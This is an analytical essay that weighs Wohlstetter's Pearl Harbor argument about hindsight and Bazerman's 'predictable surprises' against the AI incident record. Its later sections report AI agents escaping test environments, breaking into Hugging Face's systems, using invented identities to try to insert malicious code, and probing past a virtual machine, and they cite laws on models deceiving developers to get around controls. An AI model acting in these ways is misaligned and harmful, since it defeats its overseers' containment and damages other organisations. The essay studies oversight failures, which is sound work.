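# Were the warning signs of AI misuse and failure obvious only in hindsight? Wohlstetter's Pearl Harbor argument and the AI incident record

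## What counts as a warning sign, and how AI incidents are recorded

Investigators of a disaster nearly always find earlier evidence that pointed to it. Scholars of military surprise have long asked whether people could have recognised such evidence at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that the signs of the attack on Pearl Harbor look clear only because the attack happened. The same question now comes up about harms involving artificial intelligence (AI), such as road crashes, fraud with cloned voices, false citations in court papers and software agents that break into computer systems.

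*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an event of 20 April 2026 in which a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and floodwater swept it into a waterway. In January another Waymo taxi had reportedly driven onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and nine days before the flood others had reportedly entered closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. Should the company have heeded those events as warnings, or do they look like warnings only because a car later ended up in the water?

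### Three meanings of "obvious"

People who say afterwards that the signs were obvious may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that there was evidence relevant to the coming harm, either in an earlier event or in something written down. A stronger claim is that a competent person who had this evidence, but didn't know the outcome, would have expected roughly what followed. The third claim is that someone should have acted.

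People can have a duty to act without clear evidence. Suppose burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm in a block of flats every week. A tenant who hears it again will probably think there is no fire, but should leave anyway, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could be fatal. Clear evidence also does not always create a duty to act. Engineers may know that a river will flood a town at some point in the next century, and the town may still have good reason to stay where it is.

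Each claim therefore needs its own proof. A dated document, such as an old memo, is enough to show that evidence existed, but people often treat it as proof of all three claims. Showing that the evidence's meaning was clear requires knowing what else the people who had it were looking at and what they expected. Whether they should have acted depends on what the precaution would have required them to spend or give up, how often similar alarms had come to nothing, and who had the authority to decide.

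### Signals, noise and near misses

A signal is evidence that points to a particular coming harm. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant to that harm or points to something else. A damp patch on the ceiling below a bathroom is a signal if it comes from a pipe that bursts the following week and noise if it comes from an overfilled bath, but it looks the same in both cases.

Conflicting indications are pieces of evidence, available at the same time, that support different expectations. If the sky is dark but the forecast is dry, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to weigh both, since both are relevant. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge it more predictable than it was. For example, a football supporter might give their team an even chance on Friday and, after it loses, insist on Sunday that defeat was always coming.

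Two kinds of earlier event often serve as warnings. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driver running a red light when the crossing happens to be empty. A minor instance is an earlier, smaller event of the same kind as the later harm, such as a pan fire that scorches the kitchen of a house that burns down a year later. The pan fire shows directly that the house can catch fire. A frayed cable in that house only predicts a fire, and someone would have to know how frayed cables behave to recognize it as a warning.

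Whether an earlier incident counts as "the same kind" depends on how the harm is described. If the harm in San Antonio was a car driving where no car should be, the incident on the light-rail tracks in Phoenix was a minor instance of it. If the harm was a failure to recognise deep water, the Phoenix incident was not an instance of it. Someone who already knows about the flood can pick whichever description fits. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which a variant must involve the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. People outside the company will often be unable to apply this test because they seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) concede in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*.

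### Who keeps the record

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system's use or failure caused harm, or in which the system acted seriously outside its permitted bounds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions into two groups: most policy definitions require actual harm, while broader ones also include events that only might have caused it. The choice of definition determines whether a database includes near misses.

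The AI Incident Database, which defines incidents broadly, was started by Sean McGregor in 2018 as a spreadsheet modeled on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. They had taken in 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Several reports can cover one incident, and by mid-November the highest incident number was 1828. The true count of incidents is probably a little lower, since editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

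To become an incident, a submission has to describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and harm or credible near harm, with adequate evidence for each. The AI counts as a cause unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The bar for harm is fairly low, and an unjustified account suspension can meet it. A hazard with no event attached goes into a separate class of "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of such material two years after the public launch, which did not meet the entry criteria because no risk had yet turned into an event. Atherton and McGregor expect the record to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations.

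The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, compiles its monitor from news articles rather than submissions. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The page gives the number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. By 10 November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the volunteer-fed database.

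The monitor is large partly because the term "hazard" is applied loosely. Its hazards for early November included Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a German official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Neither is a near miss, because no incident came close to happening. The monitor also leaves out whatever the press ignores. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later ones are likely to become separate events. This is a problem because evidence of what people knew beforehand often comes out months later, in lawsuits and inquiries.

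The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model labels 1,600 incidents from the database by cause, type of harm and severity. These labels are uncertain. In a pilot described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An older version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of reported incidents as arising before deployment, when a developer might see the first signs of trouble.

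Company disclosures could fill that gap, but companies mostly decide for themselves whether to make them, and nobody keeps a common list from which to count them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability law. A plaintiff's lawyer would especially want a frank written account of what went wrong, so the people best placed to understand a failure have reason not to describe it. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, and keep them private. Internal records like these would show how much a developer knew in advance, which is at issue in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even internal monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

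Official reports and investigations begin with a legal trigger. Under the EU AI Act, the trigger is a "serious incident", which means realised harm. The deadline for notifying the authorities is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. These laws leave out everything below the most serious cases, and McGregor notes that no system yet exists for collecting and distributing such reports at scale, so no total is available.

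### Why the record is selected by outcome

Because of how entries are created, these sources, taken alone, make warnings look better than they were. In April 2026, for example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. The editors recorded it as an incident because the filing was a public event with identifiable consequences.

When people look back at a court filing that cites an invented case, they can expect to find the usual warning signs, such as a tool with a history of inventing cases or a draft that nobody checked. Other lawyers have used the same tools under the same pressure, and either the tool made no error or a colleague removed the invented case before filing. Those drafts never reach the database, because Atherton and McGregor presumptively exclude errors that stay within testing or private drafting and have no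 consequential use. The exclusion is sensible for a catalogue of harms, but it means that readers see only the unchecked drafts that ended up in court. They may be able to count how many of the recorded harms followed an unchecked draft, but they can't tell how often an unchecked draft leads to harm.

Searching backward for older cases also affects which events enter the database. Atherton, who edits it, describes noticing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and then searching older local coverage for earlier cases. This added events that the international press had missed, but it also produced a cluster, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency. The Waymo entries belong to the same batch of 148, which editors added between May and July 2026, so the January event on the Phoenix tracks entered the database only after the April flood. The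 flood may not have prompted the search, but a reader who sees the entries in order of event date could easily assume that the database already contained a warning in January.

Near misses, in which the signs appeared but the harm did not, should correct some of this, but the correction is small. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. They would include a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. In one early set of coded entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

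The editors' guide lists hindsight bias as a common error and defines it as treating a risk as obvious at the time because of a later recall or verdict. Under the guide, editors should keep events in chronological order and separate what was known at each stage. This is good practice for writing an entry, but it cannot provide the harmless cases.

### What analysts can infer

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports then in the database. It concluded that the data reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Even the number of reports per incident was a poor guide to public interest, because it depended on a few prolific submitters. One of them said they stopped submitting reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time.

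Among the recorded incidents, cases in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up almost 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response, so a clearly identifiable culprit did not make a response more likely. This comparison is between incidents in the database, so it requires no assumption about how many others went unreported.

Incident counts alone can't show whether the rate of harm is rising. McGregor separates harm from exposure with the example of autonomous cars, which are becoming safer per mile but covering more miles, so the number of crashes could still rise. News-based counts also follow editors' interests, so the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's figures as shares of media coverage. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether to count a recurring failure as one incident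 or many. They describe finding indicators of emerging risks as an open problem for forecasters, especially for new types of failure.

The public record is good evidence that information about a danger existed before a failure. A news story about a taxi on rail tracks, for example, was published before the flood. It is weaker evidence of whether the warning was clear at the time, because a reporter does not see what else the company was dealing with that week. Judging whether someone should have acted also requires some idea of how often similar events led to nothing worse. Answering those questions takes internal logs, risk assessments and a record of who approved what, which official inquiries sometimes obtain. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published detailed findings, and a later study used them to identify 24 sources of risk, organisational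 and cultural as well as technical. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the database have no such report.

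## The view that the signs became clear only afterwards

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The attack took the defenders by surprise, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, later worked through the 39 volumes of evidence that a congressional committee had published. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she argued that the danger had looked quite different to the people who held the same evidence before the attack.

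Wohlstetter held that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy, according to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. But she denied that a competent officer with this evidence would have expected an attack on Hawaii. Her book became so influential that intelligence officers call the task of picking out signals from noise "the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem", according to Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*.

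### What American intelligence had in 1941

The best source was an operation called MAGIC, which decoded messages between Tokyo and its embassies. In November and early December, Tokyo used these messages to set deadlines for the negotiations in Washington and to tell embassies to burn their codebooks, so war was probably close. The messages did not show where it would start. Slackman (1981), in *Surprise at Pearl Harbor*, found no mention of Pearl Harbor or Hawaii in any message in the top diplomatic code. The navy's chief translator of that traffic inferred that Japan was preparing to attack the Kra Isthmus, in Southeast Asia.

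Messages in a lesser code look far more damning. Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where ships were positioned in Pearl Harbor, and the consulate answered. Today the exchange reads like a target list for bombers. But Tokyo exchanged similar messages with its consulates in the Panama Canal Zone, San Diego, Seattle and the Philippines, so an American officer could take the Honolulu ones for routine espionage. American war plans also called for the fleet to leave port as soon as war broke out, and intelligence officers assumed it would be gone before Japanese warships reached Hawaii.

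Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, said these messages would have alerted him. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) confirms that Washington never told him about Tokyo's requests. Nobody can check Kimmel's claim, because he already knew about the attack when he made it.

The only explicit warning came too early, in January 1941, when Peru's minister in Tokyo told the American ambassador of a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, passed the rumour on to Kimmel but added that he did not believe it. Japan's Admiral Yamamoto had put the idea in writing only that month, and his government did not finally adopt it until the autumn.

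Kimmel heard far more about threats to other places. Stark wrote to him on 3 July that Japan would attack Russia within a month, and warned of an attack on Russia again on 16 October. Kimmel's intelligence chief recalled receiving probably fifty reports of a coming invasion of Russia. Through November, observers reported Japanese convoys heading for Thailand and British and Dutch territory.

On 27 November Stark and General George Marshall, the head of the army, sent President Roosevelt a list of places Japan might attack. It included the Philippines, Malaya and Russia's Pacific coast, but not Hawaii. Northridge's article, also called *Pearl Harbor*, describes a military estimate from about that time that considered Japanese raids on shipping in the Gulf of Panama but not an approach to Hawaii by surface ships. Much of this information was correct, since Japan did invade Thailand and Malaya,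 and it was noise only to someone trying to foresee the attack on Hawaii.

The army's messages to Hawaii stressed sabotage, so General Walter Short, the army commander there, had his aircraft parked close together, where guards could watch them. Navy Secretary Frank Knox later inspected the damage. His *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* (U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack) notes that parking the aircraft this way made the Japanese air attack more effective. Short had told Washington what he was doing, and nobody there corrected him.

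Japan was also hiding its carriers. American analysts tracked its warships by their radio call signs, which the Japanese navy changed on 1 November and again on 1 December. The navy broadcast false radio traffic from shore to suggest that major ships were still in home waters. On 25 and 30 November the analysts wrongly placed a carrier division in the Marshall Islands, while the strike force was sailing towards Hawaii in radio silence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) argues that this silence was itself informative, but analysts misread it.

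The last signs came in the hour before the attack. The destroyer Ward reported that it had attacked a submarine, and the report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12 a.m., according to the official findings in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The admiral in charge of the naval district wondered whether an attack was starting, but dismissed the thought because he had recently received several similar reports.

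At about the same time, an army radar operator who had stayed on to practise after his station closed detected a mass of planes 130 miles to the north. This was the most specific evidence of all, but it still had an innocent explanation. The officer who took the operator's call assumed that the planes were American, probably from the carrier Enterprise. Knox thought that a warning at that point could have prevented most of the damage.

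### How the argument works

Wohlstetter begins by pointing out that there were many signals but much more noise, and that no single person or agency ever held all the signals at once. Officials in Washington also had to divide their attention between reports about Japan and reports about the war in Europe.

The number of signals would not have mattered much if each had fitted only one explanation. Suppose an officer thinks Japan is equally likely to attack any of five ports, and then learns that Japanese consulates are reporting on the ships in all five. The officer should still consider each port equally likely, because the reports would look the same whichever one Japan had chosen. Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The Honolulu messages could have singled out Pearl Harbor if they were unusual in some way, such as their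 level of detail, but nobody analysed them as a group to find out.

When the evidence fits several explanations, people tend to choose the one they already expect. The commanders in Hawaii and their senior staff put the chance of an air raid at practically nil while the fleet was there, according to the findings in Time. American underestimates of Japan's strength encouraged this belief. Army intelligence thought Japan was building 200 combat aircraft a month, when the true figure was 426.

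The most serious American mistake was to misjudge Japan's willingness to take risks. Wohlstetter found that American and Japanese planners had estimated the risks to Japan the same way, but the Americans didn't expect Japan to accept them. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling called the danger "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar threats instead of likely ones. Someone who thinks an air raid is almost impossible will naturally assume that a mass of planes on a radar screen is friendly.

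American officers had nevertheless imagined such a raid. In March 1941 the two air commanders in Hawaii wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu was an air attack from carriers, probably launched from within 300 miles. This counts against the claim that the attack was unthinkable. It counts less against Wohlstetter's argument, because the commanders had described how Japan would attack Oahu without having evidence that it was about to do so.

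Earlier false alarms made the signs easier to discount. The army and navy had gone on alert on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October, and no attack had followed. An officer who received a fourth warning in late November had some reason to expect the same outcome, just as the admiral had some reason to doubt another submarine report.

After the attack on 7 December, nobody needed to consider alternatives such as Siberia or the Panama Canal. The ship reports from Honolulu, read without those from Seattle and San Diego, seemed to have only one meaning. Wohlstetter wrote that in the context of December 1941 some of the signals were "occasionally inconsistent with such an attack". Psychologists have since run experiments on how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of what was foreseeable.

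After a surprise, it is nearly always possible to find someone who predicted it. Northridge describes an American professor with no access to secret information who said in a public talk on 5 December that Japan would attack the United States, probably that weekend, and would raid Hawaii as a diversion. The same weekend, a panel of officials, journalists and regional experts agreed that there was little or no chance of American military involvement in the Pacific. The professor's forecast shows that a person could draw the right conclusion from the newspapers, but a listener on 5 December had no obvious reason to trust him over the panel.

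### Secrecy, and the case of Cuba

Wohlstetter blamed secrecy as well as noise. To hide their codebreaking from Japan, American officials had a messenger carry each decoded message to a short list of readers and take it away after they had read it. None of the readers could study the messages side by side, and the junior analysts who might have done so did not know the operation existed. The reviewer in *Books Briefly Noted*, from the US signals-intelligence agency NSA, singled out her thesis that such secrecy often made proper evaluation impossible. Wohlstetter also blamed rivalry between the navy's war planners and its intelligence officers.

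Communication between Washington and Hawaii was no better. Kimmel and Short relied on Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target. Washington assumed that its warning of 27 November had put them on their guard and did not look closely at what they were doing.

Better organisation could have fixed some of this. The CIA's reviewer thought that postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses and that Wohlstetter was therefore too pessimistic. If so, the signs may have been clearer to someone who could see them all than to anyone who saw only a few.

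Events in the Philippines suggest that fuller information would not have been enough. The American garrison there had its own machine for decoding the diplomatic messages, more explicit warnings than Hawaii, and nine hours' notice after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet Slackman points out that it was no better prepared when the Japanese planes arrived. This also supports the scholars who dispute Wohlstetter's account and think the willingness to act was missing.

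Wohlstetter concluded that plans must work without certainty, not that warning is useless. She wrote that "we have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it". On Short's airfields, such a plan might have dispersed some of the aircraft even while sabotage seemed the more likely danger.

Wohlstetter returned to the subject after a case in which warning had succeeded, the American discovery in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was preparing missile sites in Cuba. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compared the weeks before the two crises and asked "what we knew or what we could have known" each time.

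The evidence about Cuba was mixed too. John McCone, the CIA director, wrote during the crisis that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports (Teaching American History, *John McCone*). But the Soviet government had issued a denial in September.

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons, describes how officials decided on 10 September to keep spy planes away from western Cuba. They later set that decision aside, and on 14 October a plane photographed the missile sites, confirming that there were missiles in Cuba. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*, President Kennedy and his advisers then deliberated in secret from 16 to 22 October and considered an air strike and an invasion before choosing a naval blockade. Kennedy said afterwards that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the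 first 24 hours.

A flight was a much smaller step than an invasion, so officials could justify one without being sure about the missiles. The sites also stayed in one place long enough for a plane to photograph them, unlike a fleet at sea. Still, the success was narrow, and if officials had kept to their September decision, historians might now be asking why nobody listened to McCone.

### What the argument predicts about AI incidents

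If Wohlstetter's argument holds for AI, a company's files from before an incident should contain good reasons to expect a different outcome. For the Waymo taxi that floodwater swept away in San Antonio, these might be logs of other taxis stopping safely at flooded roads, or tests in which the cars recognised standing water. Unrelated email would not be enough, since every company has plenty of it, so the contrary evidence has to bear on the same question as the warning.

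If the signs became clear only afterwards, competent people should also have interpreted them differently at the time. Records made before anyone knew the outcome would then show engineers disagreeing about a worrying test result or settling on a harmless explanation for it. Interviews after the event are a poor substitute because everyone knows the outcome by then. If the records instead show that most of the engineers expected the harm and a manager delayed the repair, the argument fails for that incident, even if many irrelevant documents surrounded the warning.

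If this view is right, the same signs should also turn up regularly in cases where nothing went wrong. Japan collected ship reports from at least five places and attacked two of them, Hawaii and the Philippines, on the day of Pearl Harbor. For AI, the comparable question is how many systems showed a given fault in testing and then worked without causing harm. If almost none did, the fault was a clear signal, and hindsight does not explain why people missed it.

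A written forecast that the harm was likely, in a particular product and within a particular period, would count heavily against the argument. A company's risk assessment that merely listed the harm among dozens of possibilities would not refute it, just as the air commanders' estimate of March 1941 does not.

### Where the comparison with Pearl Harbor may fail

The Japanese navy worked hard to mislead the people watching it, whereas most AI failures involve no such enemy. Nothing hides the fault in a driverless car that cannot recognise deep water, so its engineers should find it easier to detect than a fleet keeping radio silence. Pearl Harbor is a closer comparison for deliberate misuse, since a fraudster who clones voices tries to avoid detection. It may also be closer for a model that deceives its own developer, a possibility that California's SB 53 already addresses.

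Developers can also run experiments. Kimmel could not rerun the Japanese fleet's approach without its radio silence, but a car company can repeatedly send an empty taxi towards a flooded stretch of test track, and can search its logs for earlier encounters with water. Officials could similarly send a spy plane over Cuba. If an inexpensive test would have settled the matter and the company didn't run it, the company can't easily claim that the evidence was ambiguous. But someone has to think of the test, and people who expect only familiar dangers may not.

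The attack on Pearl Harbor happened once, so nobody could calculate how often a particular pattern of messages ended in an air raid. By contrast, many copies of the same AI system may be used in similar situations every day, so a common fault will probably show up in minor ways before it does serious damage. Engineers can then count how often the fault occurs and how often it leads to harm. Those counts become less reliable when an update changes the software or people start to use it in new conditions.

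## The view that the signs were clear and were not acted on

A rival explanation of missed warnings blames leaders who knew enough and did nothing. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins argued that many disasters surprise organisations whose leaders already had all the information they needed to see them coming. Critics of AI companies made much the same argument in August 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

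### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and Watkins describe four traits of a predictable surprise, as Irons explains in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (2006). Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself, and people in the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it would cost a lot now, for an uncertain and delayed benefit. People also prefer to leave things as they are, and a minority that gains from the present arrangement may obstruct change.

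New Orleans before the 2005 flood fits this description well. Congress had authorised levees to protect it only against a Category 3 hurricane, and the city was sinking. The coast had eroded so much that a local levee manager estimated that the sea was about 20 miles closer than in 1965. In 2001 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country.

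The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 are a harder case. Bazerman, in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, points out that the US government knew hijackers had tried in 1994 to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower. It also knew of a failed plot to hijack eleven American airliners, and official reports had described how poorly airports screened passengers. Bazerman concedes that nobody knew, and arguably nobody could have known, that terrorists would use four planes to attack New York and Washington, but he thinks it was enough to know that airline security had dangerous gaps.

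This makes "predictable" mean less than it seems to. The book's definition, which IBTimes UK's *UK floods* quotes, requires awareness of all the information needed to anticipate the events and their consequences. Knowing about gaps in airline security is closer to the Hawaii air commanders' estimate of March 1941 than to a warning of a particular attack.

A general danger can still be reason enough to act. Bazerman says sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion and prevented the September 11 attacks. But singling out the doors requires knowing how the attacks happened. An official in 2000 would also have had to consider bombs in luggage and guns at the gate, and dealing with all of these would have cost much more.

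Bazerman and Watkins give cognitive, organisational and political reasons for inaction. People expect their own future to be better than the evidence suggests, care too little about distant losses, and pay less attention to dangers they have never experienced. They are also reluctant to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one. Inside an organisation, each department may hold part of the information and assume that another is responsible. Leaders seldom earn rewards for preventing a disaster the public never knew was possible. Industries that would have to pay for prevention lobby against it or call for more study.

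To avoid a predictable surprise, an organisation has to recognise the threat, give it priority and mobilise resources against it. Bazerman thinks the Clinton administration gave aviation terrorism too low a priority and the Bush administration failed to recognise the problem. The criticism of the Bush administration is awkward for the theory, which requires that leaders were aware of everything they needed to anticipate the problem. That is hard to say of leaders who did not recognise it.

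Bazerman later described a failure of his own that makes it even harder to separate not noticing from not acting. According to Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), he was an expert witness for the US government in a lawsuit against the tobacco industry and felt that the government was pressing him to weaken his testimony. He was busy and unsure what the request meant, so he did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another expert had reported similar pressure, and only then realised that it might have been witness tampering. He thinks the answer to whether someone failed to notice or failed to act is often "somewhere in the middle". The second complaint also gave him better evidence than he had at first, because it made an innocent explanation less likely.

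### The argument about AI agents

Jen Easterly led CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she compared two recent incidents with the summer before the September 11 attacks. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the other, an Anthropic agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into open-source software.

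George Tenet, the CIA director in 2001, said the warning systems had been "blinking red" that summer. A memo from Phoenix reported a suspicious number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. Easterly adds that people had also described the danger before the Challenger disaster, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. She thinks institutions repeatedly discount such evidence because acting before the danger is certain seems costly or alarmist.

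Easterly is closer to Wohlstetter than the phrase "blinking red" suggests. She writes that ambiguous evidence comes to look unmistakable only after a disaster, and that officials often cannot assemble the signs into a convincing picture. She also grants that not every warning justifies drastic action. She mainly argues that governments and companies have a duty to act while the evidence is still incomplete, and she proposes a weekly council to decide how. In *Guardrails Aren't Optional*, a blog post about the Hugging Face intrusion, she put more weight on inaction, suggesting that the greatest risk may now be a failure to act on what experience already shows.

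The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, went further with the title *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In 2025 it had run two exercises in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published a framework for recognising loss of control, based on worrying behaviours such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation. By August IST could match incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, to that framework. It placed the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental loss of control.

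IST had named the kind of failure in advance, but that doesn't show it knew the failure would happen. It is much easier to match an incident to a broad category afterwards than to predict which company's tests will fail, and when. IST also wants to see the instructions the agents received, since badly specified limits might explain some of their conduct. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, had been told that it had no internet access when it did.

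IST's more useful finding is that the incidents shared three conditions. Some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The people running the tests could have changed any of these.

Security specialists at the Black Hat conference said that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. A prototype on a co-founder's home network found the control page for a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it go beyond his network. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security company, described an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine because the answer to its exercise might be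 on the system outside.

Both men said companies should treat an agent like an employee who might turn against them, by limiting its permissions and logging everything it does. Other specialists called the recent incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Johnson (2026) likewise reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts think established security measures can largely control the risks.

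Many of these specialists sell security products, so they have an interest in calling the failures preventable. Their experience can also support the opposite conclusion. If agents had been escaping since 2019 without doing serious damage, an engineer who saw an escape in 2026 had some reason to expect no serious damage then either. Antani himself accused the leading AI companies of "fear-mongering". IST notes OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had given up at the same barrier that the escaping models met, so someone who had watched the earlier models might well have trusted it.

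*Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, took the incident more seriously, calling it a "watershed moment". If Joyce is right, the breakouts of 2019 were weak evidence of what the new models would do, and the claim that the incident was "nothing new" does little to show that the models' makers should have expected it.

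The critics also say or imply that precautions would have been easy, which is hard to reconcile with the large immediate burden that Bazerman and Watkins describe. Some precautions would have defeated the purpose of the tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the safeguards to find out what their models could do. One of OpenAI's agents also escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so no fix was available. But neither fact prevented the companies from monitoring the agents. Monitoring takes staff time, and stopping a test to investigate delays the work. A company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid both, even when the burden is small compared with the possible harm.

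### Hindsight as an excuse

People who hold this view suspect that leaders appeal to hindsight to escape blame. Bazerman and Watkins predicted in 2004 that when climate disasters began, politicians would say they had had no reason to expect them. Irons notes that officials treated criticism over Hurricane Katrina as "Monday morning quarterbacking", an American phrase for second-guessing decisions after the outcome is known. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, said that nobody had expected the levees to fail the way they did. Irons replies that the Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the levees, had known since the early 1980s that they might breach.

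Much of this dispute depends on the words "in the manner", because critics and officials can each choose the description that suits them, as can people looking back at the Waymo flood. For the people deciding whether to strengthen the levees, a description was useful if it would have changed their decision. They needed to know that the walls might give way in a storm, but not which section would go first.

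OpenAI also appealed to hindsight in its summary of the Hugging Face investigation, where it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In its full technical report, also speaking in hindsight, it wrote only that they "could have". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out the difference. OpenAI conceded in both documents that there was evidence, but by writing "should" it came close to conceding a duty to act on it. The appeal to hindsight suggests that the evidence was less clear at the time, and OpenAI would have to show that from its records.

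A leader's claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster is poor evidence of whether it was predictable. Officials will usually say this whether they ignored a clear warning or never had one. Bazerman and Watkins's prediction about politicians would therefore probably come true even if the disaster had been unpredictable.

### Warnings that came to nothing

The argument is weakest in its choice of examples. Easterly's past cases are all disasters that happened, so her list has the same gap as the incident databases: it leaves out the engineers' memos and intelligence reports that officials ignored without a disaster following. We can't fairly judge the Phoenix memo, which looks damning today, without knowing how many other memos that year raised similar alarms about people who turned out to be harmless.

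FEMA's 2001 ranking looks like an exception, because the agency made it in advance. The other two disasters on its list were a terrorist attack on New York and a major earthquake in San Francisco. Two of the three happened within five years, and the earthquake had not happened by the time Irons wrote. That record is impressive, but Irons takes the ranking from a December 2001 newspaper story, published after the attack on New York had made the list newsworthy, and rankings that proved wrong are less likely to be remembered.

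An unsigned review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), criticizes the book for resting mainly on two cases, the attacks of 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. The reviewer also calculated from the book's figures that airlines would save money by refusing tighter security even if the chance of a disaster were 10% a year. The calculation works better as an explanation of the airlines' resistance than as a justification for it, because it covers only their own costs and the people in the World Trade Center had no say in the decision.

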